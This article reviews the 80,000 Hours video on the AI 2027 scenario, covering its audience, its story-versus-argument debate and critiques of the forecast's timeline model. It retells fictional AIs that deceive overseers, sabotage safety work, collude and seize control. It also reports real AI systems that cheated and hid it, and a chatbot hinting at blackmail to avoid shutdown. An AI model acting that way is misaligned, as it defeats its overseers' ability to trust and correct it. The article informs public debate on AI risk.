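# Reception of "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence", the 80,000 Hours video on the AI 2027 scenario

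## What does the video say, and how many people saw it?

*We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* is a documentary-style video of about 35 minutes that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours released on YouTube on 9 July 2025. Its host, Aric Floyd, retells a forecast called AI 2027, in which artificial intelligence becomes far more capable than people within a few years and either humanity dies out or a small committee ends up in charge. It was the first long video on a new channel, and its makers expected at most 50,000 views, but it has had more than ten million.

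80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that helps people find careers working on what it considers the world's most pressing problems, including the risks of AI. For over a decade it did this through articles, newsletters and very long podcasts. In *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* (July 2025), Chana Messinger and Floyd announced a YouTube channel about the risks of AI and what people can do about them. Messinger was the video's executive producer. Floyd, a former actor, wrote it with its director, Phoebe Brooks, who has a background in film.

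The AI Futures Project wrote the forecast. It is a nonprofit research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing millions of dollars in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe month by month how AI might get from its state in early 2025 to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at essentially every cognitive task. They wrote the story one period at a time, scrapped the first version and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it engaging. The authors say they aimed to predict accurately, not to recommend anything. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, or AGI (a system with the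 full range of human cognitive abilities), but their median estimates were somewhat later, as they explained in a November 2025 note. About a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours.

### The story up to the vote

Floyd begins with AI 2027's claim that superhuman AI will change the world more over the next decade than the industrial revolution did. He then describes what Kokotajlo predicted in 2021, over a year before ChatGPT: the rise of chatbots, training runs costing $100 million, sweeping export controls on AI chips, and models that reason step by step in text. Floyd calls him "very early and very right". He also reveals the ending within the first minute or so, saying that AI 2027 predicts human extinction unless people make different choices. 80,000 Hours later replayed the video's soundtrack on its podcast.

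The video then spends a few minutes on the real world of 2025. Floyd explains that most of what companies sell as AI is a narrow tool, and that the goal is AGI. He says few companies are seriously competing to build it, naming Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with China's DeepSeek as a recent surprise, because the only known method is so expensive. It takes about a tenth of the world's supply of the most advanced chips, and consists mostly of putting more data and computing power into the transformer, the software design that the leading developers have used since 2017. Floyd uses blocks to show the growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but does not have enough of them when the story reaches the next model.

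He then follows OpenBrain, a fictional composite of the leading AI companies. In 2025 it releases an agent, a program that can carry out online tasks such as booking a holiday. Floyd compares such agents to enthusiastic interns who are sometimes shockingly incompetent, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic released their first ones in May, a month after the forecast appeared. OpenBrain then trains Agent-1 with 1,000 times the computing power of GPT-4, mainly to speed up AI research, and keeps the full version for itself. By 2026 Agent-1 has made that research 50% faster. Each system helps to build the next, so the pace keeps rising, and Floyd reminds viewers of March 2020, when Covid infections doubled about every three days and the totals still shocked people. A cheaper version, Agent-1 mini, starts to replace programmers, analysts and designers. The stock market soars, and Americans protest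 in the streets.

China's leader meanwhile commits the country to a national AI push, and its intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's model weights, the files of numbers that would let anyone run a copy of a trained system. Agent-2 arrives in January 2027, and OpenBrain keeps training it continuously. The company's safety team suspects that Agent-2, with internet access, could break into other servers, install a copy of itself and avoid detection. In February Chinese operatives steal Agent-2. The American president orders a retaliatory cyberattack, which does little damage, and military personnel join OpenBrain's security team.

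Floyd explains that today's models often work through a problem in written English, called a chain of thought, which their developers can read. A model that thought in a denser language would be more efficient but much harder to check. In the scenario, Agent-3, ready in March 2027, no longer thinks in English. It is a better programmer than any human, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equal to 50,000 of the best engineers working at 30 times human speed. It also lies, using statistical tricks to make poor results look good and covering up failures. Over time the safety team sees less lying, but cannot tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or just better at deceiving them. Floyd calls this one of the most grounded parts of the story, and mentions real AI systems that hacked a computer to win at chess, or cheated on a coding task and learned to hide it after someone objected.

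In the scenario, companies lay off whole departments after the public release of Agent-3 mini. Agent-4 comes next, and a single copy does AI research better than any person. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at 50 times human speed, making a year of progress every week, and its employees start to defer to the system. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals other than those its developers intended. The video spends about two and a half minutes on how that could happen. An interviewee explains that developers grow an AI rather than specify its goals, training it on its behaviour much as one trains an animal, and that good behaviour in a test may be no more informative than a job applicant's praise for the company.

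In the video, misalignment also comes in degrees. Agent-2 means well but flatters its users. Agent-3 bears humans no ill will but picks up the wrong goals during training, like a company so focused on profit that it starts breaking the law. Agent-4 understands that its goals differ from humans' and deceives people to achieve them. Floyd says none of this requires consciousness. He thinks the Volkswagen Group wants less regulation, for example, even though he doesn't think it is alive.

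OpenBrain has Agent-4 build its successor, Agent-5. Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4, and the company's alignment team discovers the plan but has only evidence, not proof. Someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, the public is horrified, and a committee of ten company executives and government officials has to decide what to do. The alignment team wants a freeze. The executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that China is only two months behind. Floyd asks viewers to pause and work out how they would vote.

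### The two endings

In the video's first ending, which Floyd presents as the authors' best guess, the committee votes six to four to carry on. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 with one goal, to make the world safe for itself and Agent-5. Agent-5 wins the committee over with profitable prototypes, cures for diseases and ways to beat China, and soon the government and the military depend on it. By 2028 it is in secret contact with its Chinese counterpart, which is also misaligned. The two stoke the arms race, because frightened governments hand over more power, and then broker a peace treaty under which both countries replace their systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which thereby gains control of the Earth. Consensus-1 builds factories and gathers resources, and humanity eventually goes extinct because it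 is in the way, not because Consensus-1 set out to kill anyone. Floyd compares this to people killing off chimpanzees to build Kinshasa.

In the other ending, the vote is six to four for slowing down. OpenBrain isolates Agent-4, brings in dozens of outside researchers, finds that the system has been sabotaging their work, and shuts it down. It returns to older models and builds Safer-1, which thinks only in English so that people can follow it. The president uses the Defense Production Act to merge the remaining American AI projects, which gives OpenBrain half of the world's AI computing power and lets it regain its lead. By 2028 Safer-4 is much smarter than any human and shares human goals. It helps negotiate a real treaty with China, this time with the American government informed throughout. Fusion power, cures for many diseases and a universal basic income follow, but the same ten people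 still control Safer-4. One speaker in the video describes this outcome as humanity muddling through, getting "only somewhat lucky", and ending up with a kind of oligarchy.

### The last eight minutes

The scenario and its explanatory asides take up nearly 23 minutes, according to the chapter times in a copy of the YouTube description on Video Highlight's page *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*. Floyd then gives his own view of the scenario. He thinks it "very unlikely that things play out exactly as the authors depicted", but also that anyone who treats it as pure fiction is missing the point, because the real world already shows the beginnings of a race in which caution conflicts with the wish to get ahead.

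He says he does not want to accept the forecast uncritically, and plays a run of short clips from people who dispute parts of it. Their objections pull in different directions:

- The hopeful ending makes alignment far too easy. People slow down a little, ask the AI to solve the problem, and it works, which the speaker calls a fantasy story.
- The public would not accept either ending, so both assume that democratic influence over events has collapsed.
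- People have been wrongly announcing that AGI is just around the corner for 12 or 15 years, and it will take at least another decade, probably much longer.
- No existing trend line leads straight to full automation, and the step from automated research to radically superhuman AI should take longer than the authors have it. The date offered in this part is around 2031.

Floyd replies that none of these experts doubts that a wild future is coming, and that they disagree only about whether today's kindergartners will finish college before it arrives. He reads out a statement by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who says that dismissing superintelligence as science fiction is a sign of unseriousness, because even many sceptics think it could be built within a decade or two. The passage from Floyd's own doubts to Toner's statement lasts about two and a half minutes.

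The video then gives three takeaways. The first is that AGI could be here soon, because no grand discovery seems to be needed. The second is that by default nobody should expect to be ready for it, because the incentives favour building machines that people can neither understand nor switch off. The third is that AGI is about more than technology, and Floyd lists geopolitics, jobs, power and who gets to control the future. Between the first and second takeaways, a speaker discusses the committee and says it is frightening that even the good ending leaves most of the Earth's resources with fewer than a dozen people. Floyd adds that reading AI 2027 made him want to call his family.

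The video has little policy content. An interviewee argues that companies should not be allowed to build superintelligence until they can make it safe and democratically accountable, concedes that no state or country can bring this about alone, and recommends transparency rules in the meantime. Floyd's requests to viewers are even less specific. He asks them to learn more, look for openings where their skills are useful, talk to friends and family, leave a comment, and share the video, perhaps with a sceptical friend or a member of Congress.

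The concrete steps are in the description below the video. As shown on Video Highlight, the description links to 80,000 Hours' career pages and job board, a two-hour course on the future of AI, a research training programme, a tool for writing to American or British representatives in 60 seconds, and advice on how a family can prepare. The makers later added to the top of the description an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe.

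### The audience

Before the release, the team expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views, Messinger recalled in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025). 80,000 Hours gave the video an initial audience by announcing it in *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*, sent to a newsletter list of more than 500,000 people. On the third day, a commenter on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, reported 178,000 views. Another commenter in the same thread reported 800,000. A later 80,000 Hours job notice, *Expression of interest*, listed over three million views and more than 100,000 channel subscribers.

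Messinger's retrospective, published on 24 December 2025, gave the video's total as 8.9 million views, nearly 180 times the top of the range the team had expected. (Her table dates the count to December 2024, evidently a mistake, since the video did not yet exist.) Only 4% of the traffic came from outside YouTube, so the newsletter and social media can directly account for little of it. YouTube's own recommendations presumably brought in most of the views, and Messinger noticed that the share of people who clicked on the video rose as YouTube showed it to people beyond the first wave of viewers.

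She also thought by then that the views had very much tailed off. They had slowed, but Messinger and Floyd (2026) reported in *New Video* on 10 March that the video had recently crossed ten million, so it had gained about another million in eleven weeks. The latest published figure is still "10M+", from 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2026), a job notice with a deadline in late May. These figures count views, and one person can account for several, so nobody knows how many people saw the video.

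### Where people discussed it

The video drew by far the most reactions on YouTube, with about 35,000 comments by December 2025. The more sustained argument took place on the EA Forum, with smaller contributions on Substack, on podcasts and on LessWrong, a related forum for people interested in rationality and AI risk. Messinger and Floyd's launch post on LessWrong drew only a handful of replies, mostly congratulations. One reader asked how the team decided how much background to assume and how "doom-y" to sound. Another, who had already read AI 2027, found the video more moving.

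The same post on the EA Forum drew many more comments, a large share of them about the job board that the video sends viewers to. An academic who had once written a report with OpenAI researchers followed the links in the week of the release and found that three of the top five jobs were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He thought safety staff at such companies often end up helping to ship products and make their employers seem more trustworthy than they are, and he wanted 80,000 Hours to flag these jobs or list them separately. Another commenter called the whole industry evil and reckless and wanted the listings removed. A staff member replied that the board excludes jobs developing more capable AI at the leading companies and lists only those where 80,000 Hours believes a person can contribute to safety. Other commenters said they would rather have worried people in those jobs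 than indifferent ones. The forum had argued about this before, but the video made the issue more urgent because a far larger and less experienced audience was now following the links.

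## Why tell one story instead of making the general argument?

80,000 Hours opened its channel with a story instead of a film about why AI might be an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Chana Messinger and Floyd explained in their launch post that the channel was still unknown, and they thought the more general film "might depend more on pre-existing trust to succeed". Strangers have to decide early on whether someone arguing that humanity could go extinct deserves half an hour of their time, but to keep watching a story they only need to be curious about what happens next.

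Messinger and Floyd hoped viewers would come away believing that superintelligence is plausible, that it might come soon, that it might determine much of how the coming decades go, and that it is not on track to go well. They had in mind a thoughtful viewer who has loosely followed AI since ChatGPT and has no settled view of it. They wanted to give that viewer a trajectory to fit the news into, which they thought would explain more than calling it all hype. A month-by-month scenario provides such a trajectory almost automatically.

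Apart from its emotional effect, the best reason to tell a story is probably that it can also convey technical material. Messinger wrote in her retrospective that when the team picks subjects, it looks for "stories we can attach important technical points to, rather than pure explainers". For example, the video explains chains of thought just as Agent-3 stops thinking in English, so viewers have a reason to care whether anyone can read them.

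Another of Kokotajlo's reasons for writing AI 2027 as a story was to "wake up the world", as he told the 80,000 Hours podcast. The heads of AI companies say they are a few years from building superhuman systems. He said that many of their researchers, though by no means all, believe this claim, which is easy to dismiss as marketing. He wanted the public to see what these people expect to happen, and the scenario can show that even if it never comes true. 80,000 Hours had a similar hope for the video, and told its newsletter subscribers that it was time for the broader public to join the conversation.

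One LessWrong reader found the video more moving than AI 2027, which tells the same story and which they had already read. Their comment is evidence of what a good presenter and good pictures add to a story. It is little evidence of how stories compare with arguments, though people sometimes cite reactions like this to show the power of stories. The same is true of the comment from an EA Forum user who had avoided AI 2027 for the sake of their mental health and said that Floyd's manner helped them get through the dark parts.

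### Two meanings of trust

One reader of the launch post on the EA Forum had the opposite intuition, arguing that a specific set of predictions requires more trust in the presenter than an abstract model does, as long as the model's assumptions and the alternative explanations are stated openly.

Messinger and Floyd mostly use "trust" to mean that a stranger will keep watching, while their critic uses it to mean that the stranger has grounds for believing what the film says. A viewer who knows nothing about Floyd can still think through the claim that good behaviour in a test may not reveal an AI's real goals. But when Floyd says that Agent-1 makes AI research 50% faster, the viewer can only rely on the people who came up with the number.

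A long story also depends on many such steps all happening. If there are ten, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole sequence has a chance of about 11%. The general claim that people could lose control of AI doesn't depend on any one sequence, so it could still be true if several of the steps didn't happen. The critic is therefore right that the general argument gives better grounds for belief than the story does.

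Some evidence supports the makers on getting people to watch. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reported that ControlAI, a British nonprofit, had received just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator brought 1.6 million. An established creator brings both an audience and trust, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. It does show how little attention an unknown organisation can expect, yet AI in Context got millions of views when it was just as unknown.

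Still, attracting attention isn't enough to justify the beliefs in the makers' four messages. A coherent story can help show that superintelligence is plausible. It gives less support to the claim that superintelligence will come soon, because the dates come from the authors' own forecasts. It gives even less support to the claim that things are not on track to go well, because that claim is about most of the ways the future could go.

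The film still relied on viewers' trust. It drew on Kokotajlo's credibility by opening with his successful predictions from 2021, and Messinger lists "credibility signals" such as citing serious researchers among the reasons it did well. But when one EA Forum commenter showed the video to some acquaintances, they dismissed the channel as more AI hype and doom.

### Does the video make an argument?

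Matt Reardon, who used to work at 80,000 Hours, wrote a critique of the video. According to Messinger's retrospective, Reardon's main complaint was that the video doesn't make an argument, and he thought the channel's second film did better. In the retrospective, Messinger mentions the critique in two sentences and doesn't respond to it. He and Reardon are friendly opponents who host *Expected Volume*, a podcast of unscripted conversations. Its fifth episode was about the video, and Reardon counts it among their best.

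Floyd does give reasons, including how developers train AI and how competition rewards haste, so the complaint is too strong if taken literally. But he gives them in asides and in the last eight minutes, and never lays them out as premises that lead to a conclusion. A viewer who doubts one of them therefore can't easily work out how that affects the rest.

Many viewers won't have heard all of them, either. By Messinger's figures, the average view lasted 29% of the film, or about ten minutes. Unless people skipped ahead, fewer than four in ten views can have reached the last eight minutes, so most of the audience got the argument only from the story and its asides.

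A later EA Forum post made a more general objection to narrative arguments, using AI 2027 as its most prominent example. The author uses the term for arguments that present a chain of events as likely or even inevitable because it makes a coherent story. Such an argument works only if the story's logic matches how causes work in the real world, and the story itself can't establish that. Someone can always write another story with a different ending. The author accepts stories as a way to explain evidence, but not as a substitute for it, and considers the forecasting models behind AI 2027 too faulty to provide that evidence.

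AI 2027 illustrates the point about endings, since the votes of a couple of committee members decide whether it ends in extinction or a kind of oligarchy. A defender could reply that a scenario is meant to show which decisions might matter. A story with dates also has an advantage over an abstract argument, because events can prove it wrong. Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions could be tested this way and did well, which is a reason to take his later ones more seriously. But the predictions Floyd cites are little evidence of whether a superintelligent AI would deceive its makers and take over.

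### Was it the story that drew the audience?

Messinger thinks the format helped: "It's a story, so people are compelled to keep watching". Her figures give this only weak support. The average view of the AI 2027 film lasted 29% of its running time, which falls between the figures for two earlier, more conventional 80,000 Hours videos, on AI risk (23.3%) and biological threats (34.8%). The comparison is rough because percentages tend to be lower for longer videos and the AI 2027 film reached a far wider audience. Still, if stories were exceptionally good at keeping people watching, one might expect the film to have a higher percentage.

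The subject probably mattered more. Messinger says AI 2027 "seems to do well by default" and points to two other films about it. BBC World Service's *AI2027* (2025), an eight-minute film that recreated scenes from the scenario with generative AI tools, was by her account an outlier success for the BBC. A video by the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan did 8.1 times as well as Yoganathan's average. These films had different presenters and budgets and looked nothing like the 80,000 Hours video, which suggests that the scenario itself was a large part of the appeal.

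There are reasons to be careful with this. Messinger was picking out successes, and there may be other AI 2027 videos that few people watched. The BBC film came out on 1 August 2025, three weeks after the 80,000 Hours one, and may have benefited from interest that the earlier film helped to create. Its description already mentions "many viral videos" about the scenario. Because AI 2027 is both a subject and a story, its popularity can't show how a plain argument about the same risks would have done.

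The channel's second film allows the reverse comparison because it has roughly the same craft and a different subject. Its launch post, *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*, describes it as the story of how Musk's chatbot Grok turned in 2025 from a fairly neutral commentator into a sexually harassing troll that called itself "MechaHitler". The film had the same host and a similar style, and Messinger assumes it took about as many staff hours. Its direct costs were higher, at about $64,000 compared with $50,000.

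| | AI 2027 film | MechaHitler film |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 9 July 2025 | 2 October 2025 |
| Views by late December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Average share of the film watched | 29% | 35% |
| Traffic from outside YouTube | 4% | 1.1% |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |

The second film later passed three million views, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026). This shows that the team could reach millions of people without AI 2027, though the AI 2027 film drew about three times as many views. The first film's head start doesn't explain the whole gap, because it still got more views than the second on most days after the second came out. Messinger guesses that people shared the second film less, that its story trailed off, and that a new channel's second release is less exciting than its first.

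The MechaHitler film did better on the measures that ought to reflect craft. Viewers watched a larger share of it, and people who saw its thumbnail were more likely to click. Yet it got less than a third of the AI 2027 film's views, so YouTube must have shown its thumbnail to far fewer people. The published figures don't explain why YouTube recommended the AI 2027 film so much more widely.

The team also tests how its videos are packaged. According to *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails*, it makes dozens of thumbnails for each video, most of them after the launch. The team runs each test for about six hours, changes the titles too, and finds it hard to predict what will work. Messinger called this testing crucial to the first film's success.

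She may well be right, judging by the experience of Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety and has advised the channel. Spartz told The Philadelphia Inquirer that one of his videos flopped at first. It covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot hinted that it might use blackmail to stop people switching it off. He changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, and the video went on to get ten million views. This is only his account, and other things may have changed at the same time. But the video's subject and craft stayed the same, and it reached as many people as the story of AI 2027 even though it was about a laboratory experiment.

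Spartz has nevertheless moved towards stories himself, including some about how superhuman AI could take over, because he thinks they evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". On balance, the subject and the packaging seem to explain the numbers better than the story form does, but nobody has published a comparison of a story and an argument from the same team with equally good titles, which would settle the question.

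### Filming the whole argument

On 10 March 2026 the channel released its third film, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Messinger and Floyd wrote that they had been "circling around the central message". They wanted to go through at least one whole argument that humanity could lose control of AI and not survive. 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) put the message more bluntly, as the claim that the current path to superintelligence will kill everyone.

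This comes close to conceding Reardon's point, though neither announcement mentions him. It also fits the original reasoning about trust. By the end of 2025 the first two films had brought in almost 250,000 subscribers, so the channel could now try making an argument to people who already knew Floyd.

The film still tells a story, retelling the fictional scenario in the middle of the book, about an AI called Sable. In a note on the differences, 80,000 Hours said it had simplified or dropped several plot points to fit both the story and the book's core arguments into 40 minutes. Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours. He also spoke to the congressman Bill Foster, Donald Trump's former AI adviser Dean Ball and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who have a range of views on the book, and the film covers where its makers disagree with the book.

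Choosing this book was unlikely to satisfy the EA Forum critic who objected to narrative arguments, since the same post had already named it as another example of one. In one of its parables, a king threatens to kill any alchemist who fails to turn lead into gold, along with the alchemist's whole village. The critic took the gold to stand for a godlike AI that nobody can make, but Yudkowsky and Soares meant it to stand for alignment.

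The announcements came out with the film and give no view count, so we can't tell from them whether the fuller argument lost the channel viewers. The few comments on the EA Forum launch post were mostly warm. Jacob Peacock, who has worked on studies of factory-farming documentaries, found the story compelling but thought the film might be too technical for a general audience, and asked whether the team had tested it on one. Simon Newstead liked the narration but couldn't tell what Sable had done to stop its competitors, why its virus stopped at 10%, or why it went on to wipe people out.

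## Does the video represent the forecast and its critics fairly?

Floyd retells the events of AI 2027 accurately. He gives viewers a much weaker sense of how the authors arrived at those events, how unsure they were about the dates, and how many AI researchers disagreed with them. An EA Forum user complained about this in a long reply to Messinger's retrospective, and listed three caveats that any discussion of AI 2027 should make prominent:

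- The forecast depends on its authors' intuitions. Someone who neither shares nor trusts those intuitions has no particular reason to accept it.
- Critics think the authors' choices in building their timelines model largely settle its results, whatever data they put in.
- The forecast leans on a graph by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which shows growth in the length of the tasks AI can complete. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis think it misguided to predict future AI from that graph.

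The same user accused the makers of insinuating that most experts agree with the forecast. Messinger had already listed "too speculative" among YouTube viewers' complaints, without responding to it.

### Where the year 2027 came from

The commenter is right that the forecast rests on its authors' judgement. One of them, Eli Lifland, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the story's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. (A forecaster's median is the date by which they give an event a 50% chance of having happened.) According to Lifland's history of these estimates, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been 2027 since December 2022. That was over two years before METR published its graph, so the year can't have come from the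 graph. It can't have come from the timelines model either, because an argument that Lifland and a colleague had developed for the model was the main reason Kokotajlo moved his median later, to 2028, in February 2025. The commenter therefore overstates how much the story depends on METR, but the history makes its dependence on one person's judgement even clearer.

Viewers glimpse this only once, just before the first ending, when one of the authors explains that they wrote that ending by asking at each step which continuation seemed most plausible. Floyd introduces AI 2027 as "a thoroughly researched report from a thoroughly impressive group of researchers", and never mentions the model or METR's graph. He comes closest with a clip of a critic who says that nobody can simply extrapolate a trend to full automation.

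Floyd also doesn't say that the authors themselves expected AGI later than it arrives in their story. In the launch announcement, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, they asked whether they really thought things would move this fast and answered "Sort of no", because Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028. Lifland's was 2031, which is roughly the date that one of the critics in the video offers as a correction. Floyd presents that date as outside criticism, although one of the authors already believed it.

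Floyd's most misleading line comes in the opening, where he says the report "predicts the extinction of the human race" unless people make different choices. The line has some basis, since extinction happens in the ending that the authors found more plausible, but the more plausible ending can still be unlikely. Lifland told AXRP that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail, and that a specific hypothesis can be worth working through even if it is unlikely. Floyd conveys this much better when he says that the scenario is "not prophecy" and very unlikely to happen exactly as written. But he says so after the story is over, and the average view lasted only about ten minutes, so many more people will have heard the extinction line than this caveat.

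### The curve that forces an early date

In June 2025, a few weeks before the video came out, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered it point by point in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, agreeing with some of it and defending the forecasters on the rest.

The model estimates when AI will be able to do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. One version of it uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes 80% of the time. AI 2027 put this at 15 minutes in early 2025 and estimated that it would next double in 4.5 months. On an ordinary exponential curve, every later doubling would also take 4.5 months. But AI 2027 gave about 40% of the weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling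 takes 10% less time than the one before.

That small difference has a large effect. One of the forecasters thought a time horizon of a month and a half of work would be enough, which is ten doublings from 15 minutes. Those take 45 months at the steady pace and about 29 on the superexponential curve. Lifland set a much harder target of ten years of work, which needs a little over six more doublings. These add 28 months at the steady pace but less than eight on the superexponential curve. On that curve, the time horizon passes every target and becomes infinite within 45 months, wherever it starts, because the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65 and so on, which never adds up to more than 45. When someone started the model at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, it still gave a 5.8% chance that superhuman coders would arrive in 2025.

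Mowshowitz agrees that this result shows something was wrong, and that the authors should have included more uncertainty. But he says they never meant the model for such a starting point, and he doesn't mind if it produces nonsense once AI is superhuman. He also finds the assumption behind the curve reasonable, because someone who can work reliably on a project for a year has already solved most of the problems of working on one for ten. Titotal doubts that this carries over to language models, which learn from examples and have far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short tasks. Titotal also fitted a different accelerating curve to METR's data. It matched about as well, but gave a time horizon of a few months in 2030 instead of an infinite one. With so few data points, choosing between the two curves is again a matter of judgement.

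The authors preferred another version of the model, which depends less on this curve and adds estimates of how long AI will take to overcome other obstacles. Titotal objected that those estimates were guesses too. However, Lifland calculated that anyone who accepts the rest of the model should give superhuman coders more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, even if they are confident that the time horizon won't grow superexponentially. So the critique removes much of the support for the early date but doesn't show that the date is impossible.

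Kokotajlo and Lifland promised to fix most of the mistakes and paid titotal $500 for finding them. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and called their forecast "(unfortunately)" the best in the world. At first they said the critique wouldn't move their median much. Lifland later withdrew this, and in July 2025, the month of the video's release, he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. A year later the AI Futures Project itself wrote that the time-horizon method "has huge weaknesses", including disagreement about how superexponential the trend is.

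Floyd didn't need to explain this mathematics, since he never uses the model to persuade anyone. But calling the report thoroughly researched suggests that its dates have a firmer technical basis than they do. Messinger says the video launched four and a half weeks after shooting ended, so the critique probably appeared while the team was editing. She says the team often adds voiceover at that stage. A sentence saying that the dates were educated guesses, and that the authors' own medians were later, would have fixed most of the problem.

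### Are flawed forecasts still useful?

Titotal mainly worried that people were making life decisions based on a shoddy model. Mowshowitz replied that people have to make those decisions anyway, and that seeing someone's probabilities and the reasons for them helps. He thought titotal was holding a forecast about society to the standards of physics. Another EA Forum writer, who works on AI governance, accepted most of the technical criticism but argued that doing nothing is also a bet. This writer considered saving less for a few years, or putting off having children, a fair hedge against a real chance of AGI.

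I think this is a good defence of publishing the model, because anyone can change its assumptions and see what happens. It works less well for the video. Someone who wants to hedge needs to know whether the chance of AGI in 2027 is 5% or 50%, but Floyd gives a month-by-month calendar with no probabilities.

### What the experts disagree about

The makers deserve credit for including clips of critics, especially the one from a critic who expects AGI to take at least a decade. Few viewers would have noticed if the team had left that clip out.

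Floyd's summary of the clips is less fair. He says the experts disagree only about whether a "wild future" will arrive before today's kindergartners finish college, which for a five-year-old in 2025 would be around 2042. The critic who expects AGI to take much more than a decade may well have a later date in mind, and doesn't mention a wild future in the clip. Two of the other objections, about the ease of alignment and about public consent, do not concern timing.

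He then goes further in his own takeaways, saying that "no grand discovery" seems to stand between us and AGI. Many experts disagreed at the time. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published a few months before the video, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In a late 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers' median dates for human-level AI were between 20 and 90 years later than the scenario's, depending on how the question defined it. AI has advanced a great deal since both surveys, so they are poor evidence of when AGI will arrive, but they show what experts believed around the time Floyd was speaking. Opinion was still divided in April 2026, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, acknowledged that many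 researchers had longer timelines than the people at AI companies who expected automated research soon.

Even Kokotajlo doesn't seem to think that today's methods will be enough to reach superintelligence. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode that replayed the video, he said he expects companies to automate AI research first, then achieve the "paradigm shifts that people are talking about", and only then reach true superintelligence. His forecast includes those shifts, but it depends on AI making the necessary discoveries quickly.

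The charge that the video implies that experts agree with AI 2027 is mostly right. Floyd never says that most experts accept the scenario, and he shows some who don't. But he opens by saying that politicians and the world's most cited computer scientist took notice of it, leaves the critics until late in the film, and then reduces their objections to a disagreement about dates.

### What happens when the date slips

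Putting a year in a forecast's title makes it easy to mock once the year looks wrong, a point that came up in the comments on *effective altruism has very good epistemics*, a 2026 EA Forum post. One commenter called AI 2027 an example of putting made-up numbers into a simple model and presenting the scary output as a forecast, and criticised 80,000 Hours for making it the subject of the channel's first video. The commenter thought a bad quantitative model is often worse than none because it creates an impression of rigour.

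A second commenter had no objection to rough numbers, but said that presenting the authors as top experts was "proved absurd within months", when they pushed the prediction back to 2029. The commenter did credit them for changing their minds. A third replied that readers nearly always ignore the dozen or so caveats that authors include, then accuse them of claiming to be rigorous. A fourth blamed the title, arguing that readers would have found the uncertainty harder to ignore if it had been "AI 2027-2047". The commenter added that even this range would have understated the uncertainty, since Kokotajlo's and Lifland's 10th and 90th percentile dates for superintelligence are more than 100 years apart.

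The point about ignored caveats is a fair defence of the written forecast, but Floyd passed on so few of them that his viewers had little to ignore. The second commenter's complaint also needs correcting. 2027 was the authors' single most likely year and the later dates were medians, so comparing them exaggerates the change. The AI Futures Project complained that The Guardian and several other outlets had made the same mistake. The medians themselves did slip, though, and then partly recovered:

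| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (AI 2027 published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The April 2026 dates follow from the AI Futures Project's statement that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half, mainly because AI coding agents had improved faster than the project expected. The project's next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the forecasts only slightly earlier. In an interview recorded in late July 2026 (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median for a different milestone, the full automation of AI research.

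The objection has some force, because newspapers did turn the slip into a story. This is a particular problem for a video, since millions of people had watched this one by the time Kokotajlo's median reached 2030, and few of them will have read his later updates. Still, given how 2026 has gone, it was too hasty to conclude from the slip that the whole forecast had failed.

### How the story compares with events so far

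In April 2026, AI 2027's authors estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to between 70% and 90%, depending on how they combined the measures. At 75%, AI would be able to replace a leading company's human programmers in mid-2027. They graded their own forecast and had dropped some older predictions by the second estimate, so outside graders might reach a different figure.

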